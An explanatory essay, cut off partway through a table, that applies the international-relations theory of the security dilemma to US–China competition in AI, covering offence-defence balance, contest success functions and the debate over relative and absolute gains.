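# The security dilemma in an AI race: why relative strength matters more than absolute resources

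## What is a security dilemma, and what is an AI race?

A security dilemma is a situation in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain and Germany were in one before the First World War. Britain kept a navy large enough to protect its shipping lanes, but the same navy could raid any coast, stop any country's trade and cut off its colonies. When Germany began to build a powerful fleet of its own, British ministers thought it could have no purpose except to attack Britain. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, told the king that if the German fleet ever became superior, the German army could conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) argued that Germany did intend its fleet as an instrument against Britain,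 but that the British often overlooked how much their own navy threatened German trade and colonies in any quarrel, which the Germans knew well.

Inside a country, people can usually protect themselves without alarming anyone. Jervis observed that only criminals have reason to object when people put bars on their windows, move to a safer neighbourhood or avoid dark streets. A state has few ways to protect itself that are as harmless, and it has no police to call. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy, meaning that no authority above states can protect them or enforce their agreements. Long periods of calm are possible under anarchy, but a government that misjudges a neighbour has no higher authority to turn to.

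How much that matters depends on what the neighbour wants. A security seeker is a state that wants to keep what it has and would not attack if it felt safe. A greedy state would expand at others' expense even if it were safe. Charles Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, preferred "greedy" to the more usual "expansionist" because security seekers may expand too. A security seeker may even start a war to gain a buffer zone, or to control supplies that an enemy could cut off in wartime, which was part of the reason for Japan's drive into China and Southeast Asia before the Second World War. The British statesman Arthur Balfour once complained that every few years Britain had to hold some new territory to protect the gateways of India, and that the gateways kept getting further from India.

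A frightened state and a greedy one can therefore look much the same from outside. *Rethinking the Security Dilemma* (Booth and Wheeler, 2008) attributes this partly to the nature of weapons and partly to the difficulty of knowing what others intend. Few weapons are purely defensive. Even a shield helps an attacker who also carries a sword. The George W. Bush administration justified its missile defences as protection against countries like Iran and North Korea. Critics in other countries asked what the same defences could do after an American first strike, when they would have to stop only the few missiles that had survived.

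Motives are even harder to judge. No government can fully know another's motives, all governments keep secrets, and some deceive on purpose. A bad enough guess leads to defeat and occupation. Even a correct guess can become outdated because, as Jervis pointed out, leaders who sincerely accept the status quo cannot bind their successors to it, so a rival has to plan for the successors as well.

### Where the idea came from

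John Herz, a German-born political scientist, coined the term "security dilemma" in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Herz thought the problem arose wherever groups live alongside one another without a higher authority uniting them. This has been the case for most of recorded history, and in 1950 it was true of two blocs with atomic bombs. Each group fears attack and gathers power to protect itself, which makes the others feel less secure and prepare for the worst. Since nobody in such a world can ever feel entirely secure, the competition has no natural end.

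The British historian Herbert Butterfield reached a similar idea in a different way at about the same time. In *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict*, a lecture published in 1950, he remarked that people during a war see only the enemy's sins, but that historians writing long afterwards often find one half-right party that was too wilful and another that was too proud, and behind both a "terrible predicament" that put them at cross-purposes.

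Booth and Wheeler note that Herz emphasized how fear sets groups against each other, while Butterfield emphasized a failure of imagination. In Butterfield's account, people know that they mean no harm and cannot grasp that others might sincerely doubt it. Better mutual understanding, so far as it can be achieved, would directly ease this problem. It would help less with the problem Herz described, because even governments that understood each other perfectly today would have no guarantee of each other's future behavior.

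Jervis developed this into a theory in a 1976 book on misperception and in the 1978 article. The dilemma is more severe in some situations than in others, and Jervis explained the difference mainly by the offence-defence balance (the resources needed to attack successfully compared with those needed to defend) and distinguishability (whether an observer can tell defensive forces from offensive ones).

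### Two models with opposite advice

The 1976 book also contrasted two accounts of how wars begin, and much of the argument about China, Russia or AI is still about which one applies.

Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* defines a spiral as any self-reinforcing conflict, in which hostile behaviour by each side provokes more from the other. A spiral can occur between two states that want only to be safe. In the spiral model, one government arms, and its rival becomes afraid and arms too. The first government knows its own intentions are harmless and assumes the rival knows this as well, so it concludes that only an aggressor would have responded that way.

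Military alerts and new alliances can trigger a security dilemma, as weapons can, according to the Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the 'Security Dilemma'?* (2022). One of Jervis's clearest examples is the NATO treaty. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the US Senate that any nation that thought the treaty was aimed at it should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when no one pursues them. Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which worries only burglars. Neither man considered that the Soviet government might be honestly afraid. Glaser's Foreign Affairs essay *Fear Factor* (2024) gives a later example. As China's forces grew, the Obama administration moved more American forces to East Asia. Chinese leaders believed the United States already had enough forces there for its stated purposes, so they saw the increase as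 hostile.

In the deterrence model, weakness invites attack. A government makes concessions in the hope of satisfying a rival. The rival concludes that threats work, demands more, and then dismisses the government's warnings when the government finally changes course. The standard example is Britain in the 1930s. Partly because of their beliefs about the origins of the First World War, British leaders thought Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances. Jervis thought their policy was well designed for a Germany that accepted the status quo, but Hitler's Germany did not accept it, and the policy helped destroy Europe.

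The two models imply opposite policies. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a handout for a 2017 course on American foreign policy, conciliation is safer than threats if the spiral model applies, and threats are safer if the deterrence model applies. A government that picks the wrong model makes things worse. The handout lists questions that could help it choose, including whether the rival is an aggressor and knows that it is one, whether its claims are legitimate, at least in its own eyes, and how strong it is. Another is whether the thing in dispute is cumulative, meaning that whoever gets it will find it easier to take more. Conceding something cumulative is risky even if the rival's aims are modest, because they may grow as it becomes able to take more.

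Real states may not fit either model. Glaser pointed out in 1992 that the deterrence model assumes a rival who is greedy and knows that the defender is harmless, but a rival can be both greedy and afraid. Glaser now thinks this is probably true of both Russia and China. It is the worst case for policy, because the strength needed to deter a greedy rival also makes it more afraid.

Some scholars would stop using the term at that point. Randall Schweller held that there is no security dilemma where a greedy state exists, a view Glaser disputes in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997). Booth and Wheeler make a narrower claim, that once a government has decided a rival is a definite threat, it faces a strategic challenge rather than a dilemma. They add that the government may have decided wrongly. That possibility seems the important point for AI, because a spiral between two security seekers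 would feel exactly like a contest with an aggressor to the people inside it.

### What the AI race is a race for

People who speak of "the AI race" may mean any of three competitions, which have different entrants and different prizes.

One AI race is between companies. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) discusses a contrast that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison drew in 2023: governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while private companies lead the development of AI and compete with one another for primacy. Companies face different risks and rewards from states, and they may give too little weight to national interests. Rival firms in the same country also don't live under anarchy, because they have courts, regulators and enforceable contracts. A firm that falls behind loses business rather than its independence. The theory of the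 security dilemma therefore fits this race loosely at best.

In another race, states compete for the most capable AI models. The prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people, and beyond it superintelligence, which would be far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains why a lead in this race might not behave like a lead in battleships. AI systems can help researchers build better AI systems, which can then help with the next round of research. According to the paper, the early stages of this are arguably already visible in the use of coding agents. In the MIT handout's terms, AI may be an unusually cumulative resource.

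If the process went far enough, it could give one country a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that the country could impose its will on all rivals. Nobody knows whether such a lead is attainable. Rendall and colleagues cite writers who believe that whoever reaches superintelligence first could take over the world. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence, and others who expect spies to erase any lead. But the possibility alone may be enough for a security dilemma, because a government that thinks a rival might gain that kind of power has a reason to hurry, whatever its own aims.

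The remaining competition is over military AI, meaning the drones, targeting systems and command software that armed forces can use in a war next year. *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma* (Meserole, 2018) was an early application of the theory to this competition. Tanks, artillery, aircraft and submarines that could detect targets and manoeuvre by themselves already existed, and Meserole worried that planners could not tell how a rival would use such weapons in battle or how powerful they would become.

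Recent wars have answered some of this, but they have also increased the pressure on rivals. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) describes how smaller conflicts let armies prove AI-enabled weapons in combat instead of on test ranges, which leaves every rival less time to plan. It also reports a 2026 assessment by the research organisation RAND that cheaper uncrewed systems may make quantity more valuable, which would favour countries that can manufacture at scale, though RAND expects sophisticated weapons to remain important. A country that leads in AI models could still lack that manufacturing capacity.

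In practice the races overlap. Defence contractors have formed partnerships with leading AI companies to build military applications on their most advanced models. Companies also invoke the race between states. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, points out that OpenAI has opposed rules on the use of copyrighted material, arguing that they would hurt America's chances against China. The argument could be sincere, but it also suits the firm's business, which makes it harder to know how much of the race between states comes from fear.

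As of late 2026, the United States and China lead AI development. The idea of a race is well established in Washington. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress proposed a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, and President Trump says that America leads and will keep leading. Rendall and colleagues, however, judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Glaser argues in Foreign Affairs that the security dilemma between the two countries should be mild, because the Pacific Ocean and nuclear forces that could survive a first strike make invading either homeland virtually impossible. Taiwan makes the dilemma more severe, because China's leaders consider the island part of their country, the United States is committed to keeping the ability to defend it, and a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from there.

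If AI does what its developers hope, both countries could become enormously richer, but each may still mind the other's success because it cares about relative strength as well as absolute resources. Absolute resources are all the wealth, energy, computing power and industry that a state has, whatever others have. Relative strength is a state's ability to win or resist a conflict with a particular rival, given what that rival has. Only one of two rivals can be ahead, even if both grow rich. Thucydides, whom Booth and Wheeler treat as the first witness to the security dilemma, blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on the growth of Athenian power and the fear this caused in Sparta.

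However, writing about the United States and China in the magazine GW Research (2011), Glaser called it a grave mistake to consider only power, because distance, water and nuclear weapons can keep a country safe from a much wealthier and more powerful adversary. Anyone who claims that relative strength drives escalation in an AI race more than absolute resources do has to answer this objection. If the claim is right, two governments could go on racing even if AI gave both countries more than they could ever use.

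## When does one country's wealth threaten another?

For most of its history, the United States was rich without posing much danger to the other great powers. Jervis attributed this to geography and self-sufficiency. With an ocean on either side, the country could defend itself at little expense with forces that posed little threat overseas. The conquest of the Philippines changed this. American forces strong enough to defend the islands could also threaten Japan, and Japanese forces strong enough to protect Japan could also take the islands. The United States became more dangerous to Japan because of where its forces now had to operate, not because its wealth had suddenly grown.

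A country with vast resources can use them against another country only after it turns them into usable force, brings that force within reach, and decides to use it. Each step can be slow, visible or blocked.

### From wealth to attack

A country can't attack with wealth alone. It first has to develop and deploy suitable weapons, which Jervis thought almost always takes a fair amount of time and is hard to hide. A neighbour that sees this happening has time to respond, so it doesn't need to keep a large army ready against every rich country. But the delay only helps a country that can survive the opening of a war. Where attacks succeed quickly, even a state with great economic strength has to arm early, because the war would end before its factories could supply the army. Arming early alarms its neighbours.

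Governments watch for purchases that make no sense for a peaceful country. A new railway or port, for example, worries them more if it has no commercial value. In January 1939 Mussolini told Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, that Hitler was arming for defence. Chamberlain replied that no combination of powers could now attack Germany successfully, and asked what further armaments could be for. He was right to be suspicious, but Jervis warned that such inferences are especially likely to be wrong, because governments underestimate how much they threaten others.

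Distance and terrain can stop a country from using the forces it already has against another. Balfour valued Afghanistan as a buffer because it had few roads and no railways, so Russia could not use its superior numbers against British India. Russia built its own railways to a wider gauge than its neighbours did, which made an invasion in either direction harder to supply.

The United States and Japan tried to limit naval reach by treaty. At the Washington Naval Conference, Japan agreed in 1922 to a navy three-fifths the size of America's, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. Japan's fleet was too small to win far from home, while an American fleet would have had to cross the ocean from unprotected bases as Japanese cruisers, destroyers and submarines wore it down. Japan was therefore fairly safe even though the United States was richer and had the larger navy.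 But the margin was narrow. At the London naval conference of 1930, a Japanese spokesman complained that America would be able to attack if Japan were limited to 60 per cent of American strength in heavy cruisers instead of 70.

Intention is the weakest of these barriers because it can change without anyone building anything. Glaser noted in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* that even a country that seeks only security may attack out of fear, so its neighbour would also need to know that it was not afraid.

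### The two variables

Jervis gives the example of window bars, which don't alarm honest neighbours because they are no help in breaking into another house. A rich household can bar every window without making anyone else less safe. Few armaments are as harmless. How far a state can protect itself without threatening others depends on Jervis's two variables, the offence-defence balance and the distinguishability of offensive and defensive weapons.

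To gauge the offence-defence balance, Jervis asked how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. Suppose the answer is a third of a dollar. If one state adds $9 billion of such forces, its rival can restore its safety with $3 billion. Even if the first state regards that $3 billion as a threat, it needs to add only $1 billion in reply, and the reactions soon die out. If the answer is three dollars, the rival must spend $27 billion to offset the same $9 billion, and the first state must then spend $81 billion if it regards that reply as a threat.

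Jervis also asked whether states do better to strike first or to wait, given the forces they already have. This matters most in a crisis, when two states that could each win by striking first may go to war even if neither has been adding to its forces.

Distinguishability is how clearly the weapons a state buys for defence differ from those it would need to attack. A committee of military experts at a disarmament conference between the world wars proposed that weapons are good only for defending a state's own territory if they can't move under their own power, or can move only after a long delay. Forts and fixed guns are examples. Where the difference is clear, a security seeker can buy defensive forces without making anyone less safe. Its neighbours can tell from its purchases that it is content, and a state that plans to attack gives warning because it has to buy different weapons. Jervis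 thought that a clear distinction came close to abolishing the dilemma, while a strong defence could only soften it.

Combining the two variables gives four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Example: Europe before 1914, as its leaders saw it | The dilemma exists but is milder, and states can often all be safe. Example: most of history, when mobile armies supported fortifications |
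| **Offensive and defensive forces look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible, usually with warning. Example (hypothetical): nuclear missiles on submarines that the other side can easily hunt down | Doubly stable. Example: nuclear missiles on submarines that the other side can't find |

The submarine examples work because the hard part of destroying a missile submarine is finding it. That takes specialised anti-submarine forces, and more missile submarines are little help. One side can therefore build as many missile submarines as it likes without endangering the other side's, and the other side has no need to respond. A state that wanted to disarm its rival would have to invest in hunting submarines, which looks different from building missile submarines. Jervis added that this holds only if both governments believe that the ability to retaliate is all they need. If they think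 they could fight a limited nuclear war, or that having more missiles helps them win disputes, relative numbers matter again.

Europe before 1914 could almost go in two corners of the table. Its leaders believed that attack had a big advantage, so they raced to mobilise. Trenches and machine guns in fact favoured the defence, and Jervis argued that if the leaders had understood this, they would have been in the doubly stable world. This is hard to reconcile with his remark elsewhere in the article that nobody could have told offensive from defensive forces in Europe for most of the period between 1871 and 1914. Either way, governments act on the balance they believe in, so a mistaken belief that attack has the advantage can be as dangerous as a real advantage.

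*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* reaches a different ranking, using a model in which two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. States are best off when defence is strong, as in Jervis's theory, because modest forces are enough to deter an attack. But they are worst off in the middle of the range, where deterrence takes large forces and any wars are large. When attack is very easy, war is likely but tends to be quick and less destructive. Jervis also expected short wars then, but thought they made things worse because an easy victory is tempting, and a small country that expects to lose would presumably agree with him.

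In a 1997 article, Glaser restated the theory that anarchy is constant but the risk of war varies with Jervis's two variables. A country's wealth can alarm a neighbor across an open plain even if the same wealth would be harmless across an ocean. Glaser also pointed out that Jervis had explicitly said in his 1978 article that power matters as well.

The restatement fills a gap in the original argument. Jervis had explained that a state that arms becomes less safe when its rival arms in response. Glaser noted that this explains why the state ends up less safe than it was just after its build-up, but not why it ends up less safe than before it started. In his view, part of the answer is that the build-up may convince the rival the state is greedy, and the rival may still believe this after the balance of forces returns to where it was.

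### Can anyone measure the balance or tell the weapons apart?

Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman at the interwar disarmament talks, remarked that whether a weapon is offensive depends on which end of it you are looking at. Weapons that seem defensive can support an attack. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles to cover the battlefield. Even forts can help an aggressor. In 1936 the German foreign minister predicted that the countries of Central Europe would change their foreign policies once German fortifications in the west prevented France from coming to their aid.

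Security seekers also buy offensive weapons. Glaser's reasons include a large advantage for attack over defence, a promise to defend an ally, the need to retake territory lost early in a war, and the deterrent value of a threatened counterattack. A government that sees its neighbour buying tanks can't conclude from this alone that the neighbour is greedy.

Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, replied to interwar sceptics that some weapons were clearly offensive or defensive, even if no fine line separated the two. Jervis agreed, and suggested asking whether a weapon is mainly useful for attack or defence. Properly used, French tanks could have halted the German attack in 1940. But France needed tanks only if Germany had them, while Germany needed them even if France had none, because they were its only chance of breaking through the French lines. Most countries at the interwar conferences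 accepted that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were particularly useful to an attacker. Jervis conceded, however, that navies and tactical aircraft were hard to classify.

Realists disagree more deeply about whether a state's choice of weapons can reveal its intentions at all. According to *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden, 2021), defensive realists think it may, while offensive realists think this hope is doomed because aggressors have reasons to disguise themselves. An aggressor could start by buying forts, but it would still need other weapons before it could attack. Being able to tell offensive weapons from defensive ones can therefore provide warning, even if it provides little reassurance.

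The other common objection is that nobody can measure the offence-defence balance, and those who have tried have often been wrong. European leaders expected attack to dominate in 1914, and Britain and France expected defence to do so in the 1930s, before Germany overran France in 1940. After the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, early analyses suggested that cheap missiles had made tanks and aircraft much easier to stop. Later studies cast doubt on this, and in 1978 Jervis declined to say which side had the advantage in conventional war.

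In reply, Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* defined the balance in terms an analyst can put numbers to, as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If it takes $3 million of attacking forces to beat $1 million of defending forces, the balance is three to one. This definition settles what to measure, but analysts may still measure it incorrectly before a war, when the answer would be useful.

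### A neighbour a hundred times as rich

Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about the long-term effects of technology, argues in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that a vast expansion of resources would give countries much less reason to fight over them. However, a neighbour that becomes far richer might also become far more dangerous. Drexler answers that "defensive stability" is achievable even when resources are very unequal, so one actor's resources need not threaten another's security. He describes this idea as central to his hopes and in need of further investigation, but leaves the detailed argument for elsewhere.

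Jervis did not go as far. He thought a strong defence could make aggression almost impossible if the states were roughly equal in size. He expected very large states to be able to threaten others, and very weak ones to be vulnerable, even in an imaginary world of self-sufficient islands.

When one country has a hundred times its neighbour's wealth and both devote the same share of their income to the contest, the neighbour is safe only if each dollar it spends on defence can offset a hundred dollars spent on attack. The traditional rule of thumb for land battles is that attackers need to outnumber defenders by only three to one at the point where they try to break through. If the neighbour spent 10 per cent of its income on defence and the rich country spent only 0.1 per cent on forces that could attack, they would be spending equal amounts. But the rich country could double or triple its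 share far more easily than the neighbour could.

Nuclear weapons may meet this demand. When Jervis wrote, the United States spent less than one per cent of its national income on deterring a direct attack. He thought a state could counter a rival's attempts to gain a disarming first strike by spending much less than the rival on protecting its own missiles.

For other kinds of conflict, the calculation is incomplete because it assumes that if $3 million spent on attack beats $1 million spent on defence, $6 million will beat $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that this is often false. As both sides invest more, the advantage may go first to the attacker and later to the defender.

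One of their examples concerns zero days, which are software flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not. Suppose a country's software contains *N* flaws and each unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The attacker finds *A* flaws and the defender finds and fixes *D*, with neither able to find more than *N*. If the two search independently, the defender will on average have fixed a share *D*/*N* of the flaws that the attacker found. The attacker is left with

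*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

usable flaws. With ten flaws and five units of effort on each side, the attacker finds five, the defender has already fixed half of those, and on average 2.5 remain. The table gives the results for other levels of effort, first for evenly matched countries and then for an attacker with a hundred times the defender's effort.

| Defender's effort | Flaws left to an equal attacker | Flaws left to an attacker with 100 times the effort |
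|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

When the two sides have equal resources, more effort at first helps the attacker, because two sides that have each found only a few flaws will rarely have found the same ones. As effort keeps rising, the defender finds nearly all the flaws and little is left to exploit. An attacker with a hundred times the defender's resources does far better than an equal one when effort is low, but it too has nothing to exploit once the defender has fixed all ten flaws.

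This is the best case for Drexler's claim. If growth multiplies both countries' resources by a hundred, the ratio between them stays the same, but a defender that could put 0.1 units of effort into defense can now put in ten and is safe. Its absolute resources protect it, even though its relative strength has not improved.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of a ground invasion works in a similar way. Only so many troops can usefully fight at one point on a frontier, and attackers need more than twice as many troops there as the defenders to break through. If the frontier has ten points where they might do so, and each side can fit at most one unit at a point, then five units of defenders, spread evenly, can stop an army of any size. If there are fewer defenders, an attacker can concentrate its forces and get through. France built the Maginot Line along only part of its eastern border, partly because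 of the cost, and in 1940 the Germans went around it. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defence would have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources.

Missile defence seems different. If each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of stopping its missile, and every missile that gets past hits its target, then ten missiles against ten interceptors will land two hits on average. A hundred against a hundred will land twenty. A defender could prevent this only by filling the air with so many interceptors that nothing could pass, and Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible because the interceptors would get in each other's way. They consider it more plausible for swarms of defensive drones, which can hover and coordinate, but far from certain.

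The software example also assumes that no new flaws appear, whereas a real defender would have to find flaws faster than programmers introduce them. But if both sides search with similar automated tools, they may tend to find the same flaws, which would help the defender.

So Drexler's claim could be true, but only if the poorer country can reach the point where extra attacking effort gains its rival nothing, and can do so for every important kind of attack. Its rich neighbour can look for a kind it has neglected, and new technology keeps adding more kinds, as it did with cyberattacks. The poorer country also needs time to respond. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that extra copies of software cost very little and that some robots may be unusually quick to mass-produce, so AI could help countries turn wealth into usable force faster, whether or not it favours attack overall.

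Even a country safe from military attack might not be secure. Jervis expected that states unable to use force would apply other kinds of pressure more freely. He thought such pressure was rarely strong enough to threaten a major state's vital interests, but a country with a hundredth of its neighbour's wealth may not be a major state.

If the poorer country relies on nuclear retaliation, its safety also depends on its missiles being able to survive an attack and then reach the rich country's cities. If the rich country built shelters and missile defences good enough to save its own population, it could attack without fearing retaliation. Jervis gave this as one of the reasons for the treaty that limited American and Soviet missile defences. Even a country with no plans to attack would have good reason to object to a rival's missile shield, although the shield looks purely defensive.

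## Why does safety depend on relative strength?

A country becomes less safe when its rival builds missile defences, even if it keeps all its own missiles. The value of most other forces also depends on what the other side has. Ten divisions may be plenty against a neighbour with five but far too few against one with fifty.

Economists model conflict with a contest success function, a formula that calculates each side's chance of winning from the effort both sides put in. *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) compares a version in which the outcome depends on the ratio of the two efforts with one in which it depends on the difference. The choice matters for an AI race because growth on both sides can leave the ratio unchanged while making the difference much larger.

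### What happens when both sides grow

In the ratio form, which Hirshleifer took from the economist Gordon Tullock, country A's chance of winning is

*p* = *A*ᵐ / (*A*ᵐ + *B*ᵐ)

Here *A* and *B* are the forces that the two countries commit, and *m* sets how much an advantage in numbers counts. A country with twice its opponent's forces is twice as likely to win as the opponent if *m* is 1, and four times as likely if *m* is 2. As *m* becomes very large, the formula approaches Lanchester's much older model of combat, in which the larger force always wins. The formula can also account for quality. If AI made each of one country's units twice as effective, that country would gain as much as if it had doubled their number.

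Suppose countries A and B both start with forces of 100, so each has an even chance of winning. If AI lets both multiply their forces by a thousand, the odds stay even, although either could now easily defeat the other's original army. But if A's forces grow a thousandfold and B's only five hundredfold, A has 100,000 and B has 50,000. B's chance of winning falls to 1/3 if *m* is 1, and to 1/5 if *m* is 2. B is far richer than before, but it would have been safer if neither country had grown. It could restore even odds by committing twice as large a share of its resources, as long as A didn't respond by increasing its own share.

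The difference form is

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*k*(*A* − *B*)))

where exp(*x*) means the number 2.718... raised to the power *x*, and *k* sets how much each extra unit counts. Equal forces still give even odds. The table shows A's chance of winning when A has a lead of 10 per cent and both countries then grow at the same rate.

| Forces of A and B | Ratio form (*m* = 1) | Difference form (*k* = 0.01) |
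|---|---|---|
| 110 and 100 | 52% | 52% |
| 1,100 and 1,000 | 52% | 73% |
| 11,000 and 10,000 | 52% | over 99.9% |

If the difference form is right, B has reason to fear growth even when both countries grow at the same rate. The gap between them widens as they get richer, so a lead that hardly mattered when they were poor becomes decisive.

Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to suit a uniform battlefield where both sides have full information and weapons never lose their effectiveness. He thought the difference form more suitable where there are refuges, information is poor, and the winner gets tired or distracted, all of which are common in real wars. However, Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya sort the theoretical derivations of such formulas into four types and find that all four can produce the ratio form. That makes the ratio form less arbitrary than it looks, but it doesn't show which formula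 would describe a conflict fought with advanced AI.

The two forms also give different results for a country with no forces. In the ratio form, it loses everything to any armed opponent, while in the difference form it keeps a chance of winning, or a share of whatever is in dispute. Hirshleifer found the second result reasonable, because even a victor who meets no resistance must spend effort to find and carry off the spoils. With *k* at 0.01, a country that commits nothing against 100 units has a 27 per cent chance of winning, but against 1,000 units its chance is less than one in 20,000. The difference form therefore gives a weak country little protection once its opponent has grown enough.

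Hirshleifer asked whether two countries could both stay disarmed. In the ratio form they can't, because either country could raise its chance of winning from one half to certainty by building even the smallest force. In the difference form, the same force would barely improve its chance. If the prize is worth 100 and *k* is 0.04, the first unit of effort costs 1 and adds one percentage point to the chance of winning, which is also worth 1, so neither side gains by arming. If the prize were worth 400, that percentage point would be worth 4, and both sides would have reason to arm.

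### When should a state care who gains more?

If safety depends on a ratio, an agreement that enriches two countries can make one of them less safe. Suppose two countries each have a strength of 100, and a trade deal would raise the first to 120 and the second to 110. With *m* at 1, the second country's chance of winning a war would fall from 50 to 48 per cent, which gives it a reason not to sign.

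The realist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1979 that two states may pass up even large gains if each fears what the other would do with its share. Joseph Grieco wrote in 1993 that states seek to survive, and so are "acutely sensitive to any erosion of their relative capabilities". Taken literally, this argument would mean that the United States is harmed whenever China's economy grows faster than its own, and that the two countries could agree only to changes that kept the ratio of their capabilities the same. According to the Open University's *China and the USA*, many realists don't go this far. They expect relative gains to matter more when a state faces a powerful and hostile rival.

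Both sides in the debate over absolute and relative gains usually attributed their disagreement to different assumptions about what states want. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, attributed it to the constraints states face. A government that cares only about its own country's wealth may still refuse a profitable deal if its partner would gain more and could use that advantage to attack. Unequal gains therefore impede cooperation when war would do little harm to the states fighting it, but states can ignore them when the harm would be great enough.

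For example, suppose countries A and B each have 100 units of wealth, and a deal would raise A to 150 and B to 110. If they fight, each commits everything it has, and the winner takes all the wealth that survives. With *m* equal to 2, A would have a 65 per cent chance of winning a war after the deal.

- If war destroys 10 per cent of the combined wealth of 260, the winner gets 234. A can expect 152 from attacking, slightly more than the 150 it has in peace. B can expect only 82, so it should refuse the deal and keep its 100.
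- If war destroys 30 per cent, the winner gets 182. A can expect only 118 from attacking, so it stays at peace. B can accept the deal and enjoy its 110.

B turns down the first deal because A's relative gain would later cost B some of its own wealth. Neither country minds the other's success for its own sake. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, Glaser accused some realists, with Grieco as his example, of confusing means with ends. Relative strength is a means to safety, and a state has reason to want it only as far as it serves that end.

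*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a blog post that recommends Powell's work, objects to the whole contrast between absolute and relative gains. Its example is the 1993 agreement between China and India on their disputed border, which confirmed a line that China had largely imposed in 1962. Both countries may have benefited from the goodwill that followed, but India ended up with less land than it wanted. On this view, the goodwill was a benefit of the agreement, but the two sides were still dividing a fixed amount of land.

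The effect of pursuing relative gains also depends on the number of countries. In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Duncan Snidal (1991) agreed that this pursuit obstructs cooperation between two states. That is a good reason to treat their relations as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by arming whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual arming. But Snidal found that the pursuit of relative gains matters much less if the two states were not in a prisoner's dilemma to begin with, and less still if there are more than two competitors.

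Unequal gains are less worrying when there are more countries. Suppose six countries have 100 each, or 16.7 per cent of the total. Two of them make the trade deal described above and rise to 120 and 110. The smaller gainer now has 17.5 per cent. It has lost a little ground to its partner but gained on the other four, so refusing the deal would have left it weaker against most of the world. This is less reassuring for AI, where the United States and China are well ahead and each compares itself mainly with the other.

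### Can everyone be safe at once?

Two countries of unequal strength can both be safe. In the example where war destroys 30 per cent of all wealth, neither can profit by attacking. Schweller (2010), in *The logic and illogic of the security dilemma and contemporary realism*, uses this point to object to the security dilemma. He argues that all states that want security can usually have it at the same time, so states that want nothing else have no reason to compete for it. He also denies that there is a dilemma when a greedy state exists. If he is right about both, the security dilemma explains almost nothing.

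The usual reply is that a government does not know other states' motives. Glaser made this point against Alexander Wendt, a critic of realism who thought anarchy was competitive only if some states were predatory. Glaser argued that a security dilemma and uncertainty about motives are enough to make it competitive.

A state can try to reveal its motives by changing its forces, but *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* (Montgomery, 2006) concludes that this is safe only under narrow conditions. A change large enough to convince a rival may also leave the state exposed if the rival is greedy. Sebastian Rosato is more pessimistic. *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014) argues that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to what it intends. His later article, *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* (2026), holds that great powers are always in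 a security dilemma.

That countries can't be sure of each other's motives is a good answer to Schweller, but it doesn't show that they must always compete. In the example with the costly war, B doesn't need to know whether A is greedy, because even a greedy A would be worse off if it attacked. The more an attacker stands to lose, the less each country's safety depends on knowing the other's motives.

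### Subtracting the rival's capability

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply this kind of reasoning to AI directly. Most of their paper concerns how cheaply people can check the work of AI systems, but a short part treats the AI race between two economies. Each economy's security is

*security* = *own AI capability* − *ψ* × *rival's AI capability*

The rivalry coefficient, *ψ* (psi), is assumed to be greater than zero. If *ψ* is 1, a unit of the rival's capability does as much harm as a unit of one's own does good.

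Catalini and colleagues also assume that alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, slows the growth of capability. An economy that stops to make its systems safer therefore becomes less secure if its rival carries on. The risk of domination is immediate, while harm from misaligned AI lies in the future, so both economies reduce alignment work to a minimum. They call the result a prisoner's dilemma.

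Whether it is one depends on the size of *ψ*. Suppose capability is measured from 0 to 1, an economy that holds back reaches 0.4, and one that races reaches 0.8. The table gives one economy's security in each case.

| | *ψ* = 0.5 | *ψ* = 1 | *ψ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races and the rival holds back | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
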